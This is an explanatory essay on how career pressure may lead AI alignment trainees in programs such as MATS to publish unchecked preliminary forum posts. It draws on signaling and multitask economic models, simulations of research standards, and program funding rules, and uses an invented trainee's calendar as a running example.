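# Career Signaling and Preliminary Posts by Alignment Trainees

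## Training programs, preliminary posts and the career steps that follow

AI alignment is the research field concerned with making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Many people enter it without a doctorate through training programs, in which they spend a fixed term, usually a few months, on a research project under an experienced mentor. Trainees, whom the programs call fellows or scholars, often publish early results on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or a personal blog, well before any paper exists. After the program, these posts can help them get further funding, a job at an AI laboratory or a PhD place. It is unclear whether these career benefits lead trainees to post more and sooner than they otherwise would, and to prefer showy results to slower, more careful work.

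### How a program runs

MATS, a nonprofit that trains researchers mainly in Berkeley and London, is a convenient example. By its own count, it has supported over 500 researchers since late 2021 (MATS, 2026). Its standard program lasts 12 weeks at 40 hours a week. Trainees meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, and a research manager helps when a project stalls. They submit a research plan about halfway through and present a poster at a closing symposium. They can then apply for a funded research extension of 6 to 12 months, which MATS grants based on a mentor's endorsement and a blind review of the plan and poster. About three quarters of trainees continue into the extension.

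MATS's main program lasts twelve weeks, but not all of that time goes to the assigned project. According to MATS's *Summer 2026* page, trainees in one large group of projects, which researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research and OpenAI supervise together, spend the first week trying out ideas and get their assignment in the second. They usually get a paper as first or joint first author, but frequently only after continued funding and mentorship. A MATS trainee may therefore finish the main program with a poster, a mentor's good opinion and an unfinished project.

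Other programs aim for a paper from the start. At LASR Labs, teams of three or four spend 13 weeks in London turning a research question into a submitted paper. Anthropic's fellows program runs for four months and aims for a public output, such as a paper submission. Over 80% of fellows in an earlier cohort produced papers. Trainees in these programs may have less need for a preliminary post to show what they can do.

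### The forums and what they check

LessWrong is a public discussion site that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, founded in 2009 for people who wanted to reason better. It now hosts a lot of alignment research. Anyone can open an account and submit a post, but moderators read each new user's first post before it goes live. They look for sound reasoning, a clear introduction and some awareness of earlier arguments, and LessWrong warns new users that posts about AI face a particularly high standard. The review criteria don't include rerunning experiments or inspecting code. Moderators also monitor the author's next few submissions, and after that the author's posts appear without prior human review.

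The notice that LessWrong shows to first-time authors describes a first post as "a bit like an application" to a university, and limits new users to one post a week. When the moderators published that wording for comment, a reader objected that it would make newcomers spend too long polishing a first post. A moderator shared the worry but, after a week, had seen no obvious drop in submissions. If the notice affects timing, it should discourage rushed posts, but only from people who have never posted.

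The LessWrong team also runs the Alignment Forum, which it launched in 2018 on the same software for established researchers. Only members can post there directly, and there were between 50 and 100 of them in 2021, according to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*. Others can submit work, which the forum's reviewers accept or reject within three days. The work appears on LessWrong in the meantime, whatever they decide. In the discussion under *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, an administrator explained that the team rejects nearly all membership applications and prefers to invite people itself. The team recommends that people who want to join publish plenty of good alignment work on LessWrong, so posting earns standing in the field before any employer takes an interest. The forum also welcomes unfinished work, including any thought a researcher would raise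 with a colleague in the lab.

Readers of both sites vote posts up or down, and the total is a post's karma. The standard advice on LessWrong is to vote up whatever one wants to see more of. Votes from users with a good record count for more, and a user who feels strongly can cast a heavier vote. Comments, unlike posts, have a separate scale for agreement. Karma therefore measures interest, weighted toward the tastes of regular users, and a fascinating result that later turns out to be wrong can earn very high karma.

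Forum rules on text from language models affect how much a post can prove about its author. LessWrong now classifies text as model output if a language model wrote it, even if a person then edited it, or if a model substantially revised human prose. Authors must place such text in a labeled block that names the model. The site automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold on a detector, including those by established users, whom moderators had previously treated more leniently. A note added to LessWrong's older policy bars first-time authors from using AI-written text at all, although the site accepts word-for-word machine translations from people who are not fluent in English. The EA Forum (2026), where MATS advertises its cohorts, is instead testing automatic labels based on a detector's score.

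The LessWrong moderators justify their rule on model-written prose by saying that readers take a post as testimony. A reader who asks an author why she is so confident of a claim should not learn that she never held it. One commenter added that writing by hand is a "proof-of-work", which matters if a stranger will judge the author by the text. But the rule exempts code, as well as facts and arguments that an author found with a model's help. A trainee may let a model write most of the code for her experiment if she writes the prose herself, so under this rule her post is better evidence of her thinking than of her engineering.

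### What makes a post preliminary

A preliminary post is a public write-up of results that its authors have not finished testing, usually on a forum or blog and without prior peer review. Many forum posts are not preliminary because they announce and link to a completed paper. Authors often show the difference in the title. On LessWrong's *MATS Program* page, some posts have labels such as "[Research Note]", "[Research log]" or "MATS project summary for feedback", and others have "[Paper]".

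Two of them show how the stages can follow one another. A research note of July 30, 2025 reported that training a model on its final answers alone can make its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, less revealing. A paper on the same subject appeared on November 20. The listing shows 200 karma for the note and 75 for the paper. One pair is weak evidence, and readers may already have known the result by November, but nothing suggests that they rated the note lower for being preliminary.

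A workshop paper goes to a small meeting attached to a larger conference. Its reviewers generally set a lower bar than the conference does, and authors typically wait a month or two for a decision. They also have to fit the work into a set format and relate it to earlier studies. A full conference paper takes much more work. Several anonymous reviewers look for missing baselines and weak statistics, and authors often run further experiments to satisfy them. At NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, authors usually submit in May and hear in September, and if rejected they have to start again elsewhere. They can put the manuscript online in the meantime so that readers don't have to wait, but they still have to produce it. A post may take a few days to write, and its author can publish it the same day it is finished.

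### A trainee's calendar

Ines is an invented trainee in the winter cohort that MATS (2026) has scheduled for January 19 to April 10, 2027. She wants to know whether a probe, a simple classifier applied to a language model's internal activity, can detect when the model is lying. The program dates below are real or follow from MATS's usual pattern. The dates of her results and the laboratory's deadline are invented, and the December entry is based on common practice at American universities.

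| 2027 | Research | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| January 19 | Program starts; Ines tries out projects | |
| January 26 | Work on the probe begins | |
| Early March | Research plan due | |
| March 12 | Probe catches 94% of lies on one small model | |
| March 26 | First check finished, two to go | Laboratory job closes |
| April 10 | Poster presented, program ends | Extension application due at about this time |
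| About April 24 | Extension starts, if she gets it | |
| Mid-May | Last check finished | |
| December | Paper under review | PhD applications due |

On March 12, Ines has a headline-worthy result. She does not yet know whether it holds with a different random seed or on a larger model. The probe may also only be detecting that the lies in her data are longer than the true statements, which would invalidate the result. She needs about nine weeks to check all three, but the laboratory stops taking applications in two weeks.

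She can post in the third week of March and list what she has not checked. If she waits until May, the laboratory will see only a description of the project and whatever her mentor says about it. The extension would fund the remaining checks, but she has to apply for it, too, before she knows their results. Only the PhD committees will see the finished work.

A different cohort would reverse this. The autumn program that MATS (2026) announced runs for only 10 weeks, from September 28 to December 4, 2026, as part of a move to three cohorts a year. A trainee there who wants to start a PhD the following autumn faces the December deadlines within days or weeks of the poster session. The severity of the conflict therefore depends largely on when a trainee starts and what she wants to do next.

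Suppose Ines does post in March. She wants the laboratory to notice, but she also wants to hear from anyone who has tried the same probe. A reader who points out the problem with sentence length on the first evening could save her a month. Her wish for the job is not evidence about whether the 94% will hold up. It would be more telling if the deadline had led her to leave out a doubt, choose a bolder title, or publish something she would otherwise have kept back until May.

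### Four links in the argument

The worry about career pressure is a causal claim that depends on four conditions, which involve two terms. A selector is anyone who decides on a trainee's next step, whether a program, a funder, a hiring manager or an admissions committee. A signal is something observable that a selector uses to infer an ability nobody can observe directly.

1. Selectors reward posts. Statements by hiring managers or funders that they read applicants' posts would be modest evidence for this. Better evidence would be a comparison of similar applicants in which those with a post got further. A bare correlation between posting and success will not do, since able trainees may simply have more of both. The link would look weak if selectors relied mostly on things outsiders never see, such as a mentor's private opinion or a timed work test.

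2. Trainees respond with more or earlier posts. Here one would look for posts bunching just before applications close, and for fewer posts from trainees who already have their next position. MATS's three cohorts offer a rough test: if PhD applications pull posts forward, autumn trainees who want a PhD should publish at an earlier stage of their projects than winter trainees with the same aim, after allowing for the shorter program. Bunching alone can mislead. Seven of the posts on LessWrong's MATS page date from July 18 and 19, 2022, which looks more like a due date within the program than seven job applications. An even spread of posts through the year would count against the link.

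3. Those posts are less sound. The useful comparison is between posts that the same people wrote under a deadline and without one. If the hurried posts more often needed corrections, failed when others repeated the experiment, or lost their main claim on the way to a paper, the link would hold. Similar failure rates would count against it. One has to judge soundness against what a post claims, however. A note that reports one result on one model, and admits as much, may be perfectly sound.

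4. The loss exceeds the benefit of early sharing. This is the hardest to measure, because the costs and benefits fall on different people and many leave no public trace. Other researchers might spend months building on a result that collapses, or the author might move to a new job and never run the missing checks. On the other side stand errors that commenters catch within days and projects that someone else could start in March instead of November. Even a well-documented rise in shaky posts would leave this link open until somebody had set those gains against the wasted work.

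## What models of signaling predict about early publication

In March, Ines has to decide whether to post her 94% result before she has finished checking it. Economists have modeled choices like this since the 1970s, first for students and employees and more recently for scientists, though not with alignment trainees in mind. Such models can show what would have to be true for career pressure to produce weak posts, including some conditions that are easy to overlook, but they can't show how often trainees post too early.

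### Which posts separate strong trainees from weak ones

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) is the usual starting point. It models employers who can't tell how productive an applicant is until some time after hiring. Applicants can't change some of their characteristics, such as age, but they can change others by spending money, time or effort. Spence called these changeable characteristics signals, and his main example was education. An employer sees how earlier hires with different amounts of education worked out and sets wages accordingly, and the next applicants decide how much education to get. The market is in equilibrium when each round of hiring confirms what the employer already believed.

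Spence's central condition is that a signal sorts people only if it requires less of abler people, whether in time, strain or money. If it requires the same of everyone, people facing the same wages all make the same choice, and the employer learns nothing from it.

Spence's numerical example has two groups of applicants, worth 1 and 2 to the employer. A unit of education costs the less productive group 1 and the more productive group ½. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y\* units and 1 to everyone else. Less productive applicants skip the education if 2 − y\* is below 1, which means y\* is above 1. More productive applicants get it if 2 − y\*/2 is above 1, which means y\* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts applicants perfectly, but a higher one costs the more productive group more without sorting any better. Signaling can leave everyone worse off. If the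 groups are the same size and nobody can signal, the employer pays everyone 1.5. With signaling, the less productive group gets 1, and the more productive group keeps less than 1.5 after paying for its education.

A careful post plausibly meets Spence's condition. A competent trainee might need a few weeks for checks like the ones Ines has planned, while a weak trainee might need twice as long or never think of controlling for sentence length. A showy post, with one striking number and a confident title, takes most trainees about the same effort, particularly when a language model can write the code. If selectors rewarded showy posts, trainees of every ability would write them and selectors would learn little. Striking results can be hard to find, so even a hasty post may show some skill, but not skill at telling whether a result is true.

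A useless requirement can also last. In another of Spence's cases, the employer assumes that anyone who falls short of the education requirement is from the less productive group and that anyone who meets it has average productivity. If the groups are the same size, the wages are 1 and 1.5, and everyone meets the requirement as long as doing so costs the less productive group less than 0.5. The employer then never sees an applicant without the education, so no evidence corrects the belief. The requirement can last even if education costs both groups the same. A norm that every serious applicant has a few posts could survive in the same way, whether or not anybody learns anything from them.

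A deadline can also remove the signal that would distinguish strong trainees from weak ones. Spence pointed out that sorting fails if education comes only in amounts of one or three units, because one unit doesn't set the able group apart and three are more than that group finds worthwhile. Ines faces something similar before March 26. She can't finish her checks by then however good she is, so she can only signal with a quick post, which a much weaker trainee could also produce.

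Two of Spence's assumptions fit trainees badly. He assumes that applicants enter the market too rarely to have reason to build a reputation for reliable signals. But alignment is a small field, and some of the same people may well read a trainee's application for an extension in April and her PhD application in December. She therefore benefits from a record of claims that held up, which should discourage careless posts. His example also gives education no value except as a signal, whereas a post can help other researchers and bring its author useful criticism. Spence recognized that if an activity is productive enough relative to its cost, everyone does it and it may stop working as a signal.

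He also took the available signals as given, but a training program partly controls what outsiders see of its trainees. *Signaling Design* (2025), by Camboni, Niu and colleagues, adds profit-seeking schools to Spence's model. A school without competitors gives every student the same signal regardless of effort, much as some business schools withhold grades, and collects the gains as fees. Competing schools try to attract able students by helping them stand out, which makes the signals more informative but also increases wasted effort. The monopoly result has little bearing on a program that charges no fees. The result about competition may carry over, because programs that compete for strong applicants have a reason to give them something public to show.

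### Checking as the unrewarded task

Spence's applicants choose how much of one signal to acquire. A trainee also has to divide her time between producing a result and checking it, and outsiders see far more of the result than of the checking. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. One of their examples was the dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the skills on the test. Factory workers paid by the piece may similarly produce more goods of lower quality.

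In the simplest version of the model, a worker has one stock of attention and puts it wherever another hour pays most. She divides her time between two tasks only if another hour pays the same on both. If nobody can measure the second task, it pays nothing, and any reward for the first draws her attention away from the second. Holmstrom and Milgrom applied this to a builder remodeling a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not whether he is careful, and the job is worthless without care. The best contract then pays a flat fee with no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. This result assumes that the builder will do some work without a bonus and divide it as the owner asks.

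Selectors can measure a trainee's post by its headline number, date and karma, but the checking behind it is much harder to see. If Ines spends three weeks testing whether sentence length explains her probe's result, and it doesn't, her post gains one sentence. If it does, she may have no post at all. The more weight selectors put on posts, the more it hurts her career prospects to spend those weeks on the control.

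In the general version of the model, this conclusion reverses if time spent on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier. Rewarding the first can then increase work on the second. Writing up an experiment often makes checking it easier, because it exposes gaps that went unnoticed in a notebook. Theory therefore can't settle whether posting crowds out checking or prompts it, because that depends on how trainees work.

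Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered remedies other than changing pay. An employer can restrict the activities that compete for attention, or give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A program could try dividing tasks this way by having one trainee rerun another's experiment before the results are made public.

In the model, a single employer sets every reward and can choose a flat one. Trainees have no such employer. A program might ignore posts when it awards extensions, but it cannot control what a laboratory rewards. However, a mentor who meets a trainee every week sees some of the checking, so the checking goes unmeasured only to the extent that selectors don't ask the mentor.

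### When a flawed post pays

How much a trainee gains by skipping the checks depends on whether anyone notices. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that a trainee's chance of selection is 0.4 if she posts nothing. A flawed post raises it to 0.6 if nobody notices the flaw before the selector decides, and lowers it to 0.2 if somebody does. Let d be the chance that somebody notices. Her overall chance with the flawed post is

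0.6(1 − d) + 0.2d = 0.6 − 0.4d.

Posting helps her only if 0.6 − 0.4d > 0.4, which means d must be below 0.5. The post raises her from 0.4 to 0.48 if d is 0.3, but lowers her to 0.32 if d is 0.7.

The harsher the penalty for a noticed flaw, the lower the threshold. If a noticed flaw ended her chances entirely, posting would improve them only for d below one third. If selectors were more forgiving of an author who had listed her missing checks, so that a noticed flaw left her with a 0.35 chance, posting would help for d up to 0.8. Such leniency leads to more posts with errors, but these posts warn readers about the missing checks, so more errors need not mean the posts are less sound.

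So far we have assumed that the trainee knows her post is flawed, but Ines doesn't know whether hers is. Suppose she gives her probe even odds of being sound, a sound post is worth 0.6 with or without the checks, and d is 0.7. If the checks invalidate the result, she has nothing to post and stays at 0.4.

| | Post now | Finish the checks first |
|---|---|---|
| Selector decides after the checks | 0.46 | 0.50 |
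| Selector decides before the checks | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The 0.46 is the average of 0.6 if the probe is sound and 0.32 if it isn't. If the selector will wait, checking first gives an average of 0.6 and 0.4, or 0.50, so Ines does better to hold back. If the selector decides before she can finish checking, holding back means applying with no post, and she does better to publish. Her honesty and her readers' vigilance are the same in both rows. At even odds, posting before an early decision is better than applying without a post for any d below 1.

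The timing of the post within those weeks matters too, because d counts only flaws that somebody notices before the decision. If readers have a 20% chance of spotting a flaw in any given week, d is 0.2 for a post published one week before the decision and about 0.59 for one published four weeks before. A trainee who doubts her result and cares only about the job would publish at the last moment, while one who wants criticism would publish as soon as she had something to criticize. Posts that cluster in the final days before a decision would therefore fit the career explanation better than posts that appear a month earlier, though a program deadline could produce the same cluster.

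The example covers only one decision, but Ines has PhD applications in December, and a flaw that surfaces in May could hurt her then. The example also leaves out any dislike she may have of being wrong in public, which for many people is reason enough to run the control.

### How weak methods spread without bad intentions

Smaldino and McElreath (2016) argued in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* that standards can fall even if nobody weighs their odds as the trainee in the example does. They simulated a community of laboratories that used differing methods to test new or previously published hypotheses. Laboratories that published more had more successors, since others copied their methods and their students were more likely to start laboratories of their own. Although nobody in the simulation cheated, selection for high output made methods worse over time and raised the share of published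 findings that were false. Replicating earlier studies slowed the decline but did not stop it.

Natural selection can act on research habits because they vary, the habits that lead to publications also lead to jobs, and apprentices pick up habits from mentors and from successful people in their field. Rigorous work takes longer, and weaker methods produce more false positives, which journals publish more readily than null results. A scientist who sincerely believes in a quick method will therefore tend to publish more than an equally sincere scientist who uses a slow one, and the next generation learns from the scientists who were hired.

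For evidence that something like this happens, Smaldino and McElreath reviewed 60 years of research on statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real effect. They found that power in the behavioral sciences had not improved, despite decades of appeals to increase it. They also cited data showing that evolutionary biologists newly hired by the French research agency CNRS had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. They called this evidence persuasive but not conclusive, which seems right, since low power may persist because large studies are expensive. *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility* summarizes a related model by Higginson and Munafò, in which research groups benefit most from pursuing novel results in small studies with only 10% to 40% power.

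Selection could work quickly in training programs, where a new cohort arrives every few months. New trainees can read the posts of alumni who got good jobs, but they will find much less from anyone who spent twelve weeks establishing that an effect wasn't there. If standards fall this way, asking trainees about their motives won't reveal it, because they can all truthfully deny cutting corners to get a job.

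The simulation also fits trainees loosely in other ways. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* notes that it selects whole laboratories, and a trainee rarely founds one. She works under a mentor who brings methods from elsewhere and may have no use for another post. The simulation also applies only if people are selected for their publications. If programs and laboratories choose people mainly by mentors' reports or timed tests, careful habits may spread just as well as hasty ones.

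Competition to publish first gives scientists another reason to hurry, separate from application deadlines. *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, 2021) simulates scientists who are rewarded more for publishing a finding first. Over time the population moved toward smaller samples, which made the average study less reliable and less informative. The equivalent in an alignment experiment might be running one seed on one small model. Races to publish first also lower the quality of real research, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

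Two changes softened the effect in the simulation. One was a longer setup time for each study, presumably because someone who has spent a month on setup saves little time by halving the sample. The other was a larger reward for second place, which journals call scoop protection. Tiokhin described it in Biocompare's *Scoop Protection Helps Ensure Reliability of Science* as "no panacea". If language models make experiments quicker to set up, that is a change Tiokhin and colleagues would worry about.

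Still, an author racing to publish first can write a forum post in an evening to put a public date on her idea, then take her time over the paper. The July 2025 research note on chains of thought, which preceded its paper by almost four months, may have served this purpose. If so, a preliminary post would relieve the pressure to rush the paper, as long as readers treat the post as a claim still under test.

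### Pal and Park on papers and understanding

A post or paper tells a selector less about its author if a language model could have produced most of it. Pal and Park (2026), in *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI*, modeled what this does to academic hiring, mainly with mathematics and the theoretical sciences in mind. (They cite estimates by Galdin and Silbert that employers become worse at identifying able workers when AI makes written applications uninformative.)

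In this model, applicants have high, medium or low potential, in population shares π_H, π_M and π_L. High- and medium-potential applicants choose between deep study, which always produces understanding, and shallow study with AI, which never does. Compared with shallow study, deep study lowers a high-potential applicant's payoff by δ_H and a medium-potential applicant's by a larger δ_M. Both amounts are less than W, the value of the job. High-potential applicants have many papers whichever they choose, but medium-potential applicants have many only if they study shallowly. Low-potential applicants have no choice, understand little and have few papers.

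A recruiter sees whether an applicant has many papers or few, and whether the applicant passed a test such as an interview. Everyone who understands the field passes. Applicants who don't understand it fail with probability τ, so τ measures how good the test is. Hiring someone gives the recruiter a payoff of A if they have many papers, plus B if they understand the field. Rejecting them gives a payoff of r.

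Pal and Park then looked for perfect Bayesian equilibria, in which nobody would gain by changing only their own behavior and recruiters' beliefs agree with what applicants do. There are five if nobody randomizes. In the table, μ₁ is the recruiter's belief that an applicant with many papers and a pass understands the field, when only high-potential applicants study deeply. The corresponding belief about an applicant with few papers and a pass, when medium-potential applicants study deeply, is μ₀ = π_M / [π_M + (1 − τ)π_L].

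| Equilibrium | Who studies deeply | Whom recruiters hire | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Nobody | Nobody | A < r |
| E2 | High potential only | Many papers and a pass | A < r, B ≥ (r − A)/μ₁, τW ≥ δ_H |
| E3 | High and medium potential | Anyone who passes | A < r, B ≥ r/μ₀, τW ≥ δ_H and δ_M |
| E4 | Medium potential only | Few papers and a pass | A < r, B ≥ r/μ₀ |
| E5 | Nobody | Everyone with many papers | A ≥ r |

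E5 is the worst equilibrium for anyone who values understanding. When papers alone justify a hire, it is the only equilibrium, and improving the interview changes nothing because recruiters ignore the result.

E2 shows what a good test is worth. The recruiter's belief is

μ₁ = π_H / [π_H + (1 − τ)π_M].

Suppose 20% of applicants have high potential and 40% have medium potential. If τ is 0.5, half of the medium-potential applicants pass by luck. They make up 20% of all applicants, the same share as those with high potential, so μ₁ is 0.5. If τ is 0.9, only 4% of all applicants pass by luck, and μ₁ rises to 0.2/0.24, or about 0.83. The recruiter therefore needs to value understanding at only 1.2(r − A) to rely on papers and a pass together, compared with 2(r − A) under the weaker test.

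In E1, everyone studies shallowly, so anyone who passes the test has been lucky and recruiters are right to disregard a pass. A single applicant who studied deeply would look the same as the lucky ones, so she would do the extra work and still get no job. E1 is possible whenever E2, E3 or E4 is, so the same test and the same preferences can lead to either deep or shallow study. Pal and Park also simulated applicants and recruiters who copy whichever of their peers are doing better. When τ was 0.5, high-potential applicants rarely learned to study deeply.

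In an extension, high-potential applicants who use AI can produce far more papers than anyone else. Recruiters then know that such an applicant lacks understanding, but they hire her anyway if two units of output are worth more than r. Deep study among high-potential applicants now disappears once A reaches r/2. Even below that point, it was fragile in the simulations. As long as nobody had an enormous publication list, recruiters lost nothing by becoming more willing to accept one, and once they were willing enough, high-potential applicants switched to shallow study. Pal and Park suggest that recruiters commit in advance to rejecting applicants who offer only a large number of papers.

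In the model, "deep" and "shallow" describe how well an applicant understands her field, which the recruiter cannot observe. Someone who understands her field very well can still publish too soon, so the terms do not distinguish careful posting from hasty posting. The model also has no publication dates. An applicant's papers all exist by the time she applies, and none of them is wrong, so the model does not show whether Ines would post in March or wait until May.

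E4 also seems unlikely among trainees. It requires high-potential applicants to have many papers whether they want them or not, so that recruiters come to distrust anyone productive. But a strong trainee could leave her drafts unpublished. Pal and Park also concede that they exclude people who learn while working with AI, as many trainees probably do.

### Busy selectors and scarce places

In that model, the test's accuracy is fixed, but in practice it probably depends on how many applications a selector has to read. In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) modeled authors and peer reviewers who adapt to each other. Authors choose between work designed to get accepted and exploratory work. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and quick proxies, such as whether a manuscript looks complete. The extra payoff from acceptance-oriented work is α + βy, where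 y is the share of assessments that rely on proxies. The extra payoff from using proxies is γ + κx, where x is the share of authors who write for acceptance.

If each payoff starts out negative and becomes positive as the other side's share grows, there are two stable outcomes, one with exploratory work and careful review, the other with neither. For example, with the invented values α = −0.2 and β = 0.5, writing for acceptance has a positive payoff once more than 40% of assessments rely on proxies. A community in the bad outcome may stay there even though nobody prefers it, because a reviewer who starts reading carefully takes on more work and an author who starts exploring gets little credit.

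The same loop could develop if selectors skim trainees' posts because there are too many to read closely. Skimming rewards strong headlines, which encourages trainees to write more posts with them. But employers should have more reason to read carefully than the reviewers in the model, at least for shortlisted applicants. A laboratory has to work with the person it hires, whereas a journal reviewer loses little by accepting a bad paper. Liu and colleagues used illustrative inputs for their simulations and describe the result as a warning about a mechanism, not a forecast.

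Of these models, Wang's (2025) *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* describes the institution most like a training program. It concerns research assistants in economics and related fields who work for an established researcher, often for low pay, in the hope of a strong recommendation and a PhD place. If AI makes every assistant more productive, more of them have strong applications, but each strong application is less likely to win a place because the number of places is fixed. With 10 places, an increase from 20 strong applicants to 40 cuts each one's chance from 50% to 25%. Wang also describes "effort laundering", in which assistants let AI produce polished routine work with little thought of their own. Recommenders respond by giving more credit to work they could watch being done.

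That arms race requires scarce positions, and how scarce they are varies over a trainee's career. Most MATS trainees continue into the extension, so competition for it is mild, and the mentor has already seen their work. Competition for a popular laboratory job or PhD program is much closer to Wang's tournament. If career pressure leads trainees to post earlier at all, the effect should be stronger before hiring and admissions decisions than before the extension.

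### Limits on the number of works

Pal and Park use their model to discuss changes that several academic bodies have proposed to how they assess people. A summit on doctoral education in mathematics recommended giving less weight to the text of a dissertation and more to in-person assessment and the defense. A working group in theoretical computer science suggested that hiring committees review no more than three works per applicant and hold "chalk talks" to probe technical depth. The preprint server arXiv now limits each person to two submissions a month.

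In the model, oral examinations raise τ, so a pass means more to recruiters and deep study is better rewarded. But applicants have to know that the test is hard, or they will study shallowly and fail it. Limiting the number of works reduces A, the weight on output, which moves a department away from E5. Neither change is certain to move a market out of E1, because a department that begins to reward passes on its own will at first hire only applicants who passed by luck. Pal and Park conclude that departments would have to commit together.

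A three-work limit would mainly affect trainees with long lists. Someone with eight quick posts would have to choose three, and the time she spent on the other five would not help her with that selector. She would do better to write fewer posts and check them properly. Ines has one result and one possible post, so a limit of three would not change her choice in March, but a laboratory that accepted an update to her application in May would give her a reason to wait.

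## How programs and funders decide who gets further support

Under MATS's written rules, Ines has little reason to publish her 94% result before she applies for the extension. The decision rests on her mentor's endorsement and a review of her two milestones, the research plan and the poster. MATS described this review in January 2026 as double-blind, meaning that the author and reviewers don't know each other's identities. The rules don't require a forum post, and one under Ines's name could reveal to the reviewers whose work they are reading.

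### What a blind reviewer can see

A trainee's research plan describes a threat model (how AI might cause harm), a theory of change (how the project would help prevent that harm) and the steps of the project. Ines hands in her plan in early March, before she has her result. A reviewer can then judge whether the question matters and the plan makes sense, but not whether the probe works. The poster adds whatever she has found by April 10. A careful reviewer might notice that she hasn't ruled out sentence length as an explanation, but can't tell whether the 94% would hold if she checked. The reviewer also doesn't see her earlier posts, their karma or the experiments she abandoned.

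Her mentor sees much more, so the endorsement is informed. But a mentor who meets her every week will probably hear about the 94% result before anyone could read a post about it. The post could add only that strangers found the result interesting.

A post might still help indirectly. For the extension that began in April 2024, MATS had alumni and outside contractors grade the research plans. People like these may well read LessWrong, and a reviewer who remembers a trainee's popular post about a lie-detecting probe will recognize the trainee's poster on the same work. The current *Frequently asked questions* also says that MATS considers "other supplementary information" but doesn't specify what that includes. Posts could therefore count, though the rules don't require one.

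When MATS (2025) first announced the double-blind review, it mentioned only the research plan. Adding the poster to the review gives trainees a reason to have results by week twelve, even if they haven't tested them. This could rush their research without leading to more posts, because trainees can put unreliable results on a poster as easily as in a post.

Most trainees who want the extension get it. According to MATS, 75 of the 98 trainees in the summer 2025 cohort continued. In recent cohorts, MATS accepted roughly 80% of those who applied. If that rate held for summer 2025, about 94 of the 98 applied and about 19 were rejected. According to an announcement for autumn 2026, over 80% of all trainees continue, slightly more than in summer 2025. With so few rejections, a post can change the outcome only for trainees near the cutoff, although nervous trainees may not know how far above it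 they are.

### The rule before 2025

Earlier trainees also had to find their own funding. In its FAQ for summer 2024, MATS told anyone interested in the extension to submit a grant application midway through the program. They needed both outside funding and an endorsement from MATS's executive team. The usual funder was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants to people and projects working on risks to humanity's future. An undated version of MATS's *Program Overview* said that trainees with LTFF funding would continue, subject to the mentor's review.

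MATS (2024) still had this requirement when it opened applications for its winter 2024–25 cohort in September 2024. MATS had dropped it by March 20, 2025, when Ryan Kidd, one of its two executive directors, announced the summer 2025 program in *Apply to MATS 8.0!*. That summer's cohort was the first to apply under the new rule. MATS now arranges the funding itself, including a stipend, housing and computing.

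| Cohort | Length of extension | Main grounds for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 2–4 months | MATS's endorsement, usually following the mentor's, and outside funding |
| Winter 2024–25 | 4 months | Mentor's endorsement and outside funding |
| Summer 2025 | 6–12 months | Mentor's endorsement and blind review of the research plan |
| Summer 2026 | 6–12 months | Mentor's endorsement and blind review of both milestones |

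The older rule gave trainees more reason to show results in public. A mentor can judge a trainee from weekly meetings, but an outside funder may never have met her, and a post is one of the few things the funder can read to see how she works. Halfway through a ten-week program, she may have had her first result for only a few days, so any post supporting her application would have to be a very early one.

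The strength of this pressure depended on what funders relied on. The 2024 FAQ suggested that funders, too, would probably ask for the mentor's endorsement and would usually defer to it. Many trainees in the winter 2023–24 cohort reused parts of their research plans in their LTFF applications, so the funder was reading about work they intended to do. Trainees in the spring 2024 extension told MATS that they had been far from strong, publishable results after the ten-week program, so a funder that required solid results in week five would have funded hardly anyone. Many said that only during the extension did they produce legible work, meaning work that an outsider can find and judge quickly.

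The old rule doesn't seem to have been much harsher. Of the 50 trainees who applied for the spring 2024 extension, 36 (72%) got in, compared with about 80% now. The 72% figure may understate how hard it was to get in, since some of the 13 others in the cohort may not have applied because they had no grant. Individual grants also didn't cover everything. In April 2023, the large grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) recommended $245,000 for a London extension of MATS's third cohort. The money went to Conjecture, an AI company working with the program, rather than to the trainees.

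The rule change could help test whether trainees respond to what selectors want. If trainees were posting to impress funders, posts from the earlier cohorts should cluster in the weeks before the midpoint, and the clustering should fade from summer 2025. However, MATS lengthened the extension at the same time, which would confound the comparison. The research plan was also due at the midpoint under both rules, so some trainees may have written up their work then anyway.

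### Getting in is harder than staying on

Getting into MATS is much harder than getting the extension, which about 4 in 5 of the trainees who asked for it received. A MATS representative gave the acceptance rate as 33% for summer 2022, the first program with open applications, and 4.3% of first-stage applicants for summer 2025. Among people who completed every stage of the 2025 application, the rate was about 7%. The summer 2025 program had 98 trainees, so if roughly as many people accepted places as received offers, there were around 2,300 first-stage applicants.

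Entry is also where MATS's rules come closest to rewarding earlier public work. In March 2025, MATS said it judged applications mainly on answers to mentors' questions and on relevant research experience. It didn't mention forum posts, but a post is an obvious way to show such experience for someone without a research job or a degree in the field. People who are not yet trainees may therefore have the most reason to publish early, and a study that counted only trainees' posts would miss them.

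MATS can assess applicants on more than what they have already published. For summer 2026, it used a general application that took one or two hours, followed by evaluations that varied by mentor. These could include interviews, reference checks, coding tests and work tests, which are short tasks like those in the program. MATS sends referees its own questions instead of asking for a letter. It also bars applicants from using language models for any part of the application unless a test or form allows it.

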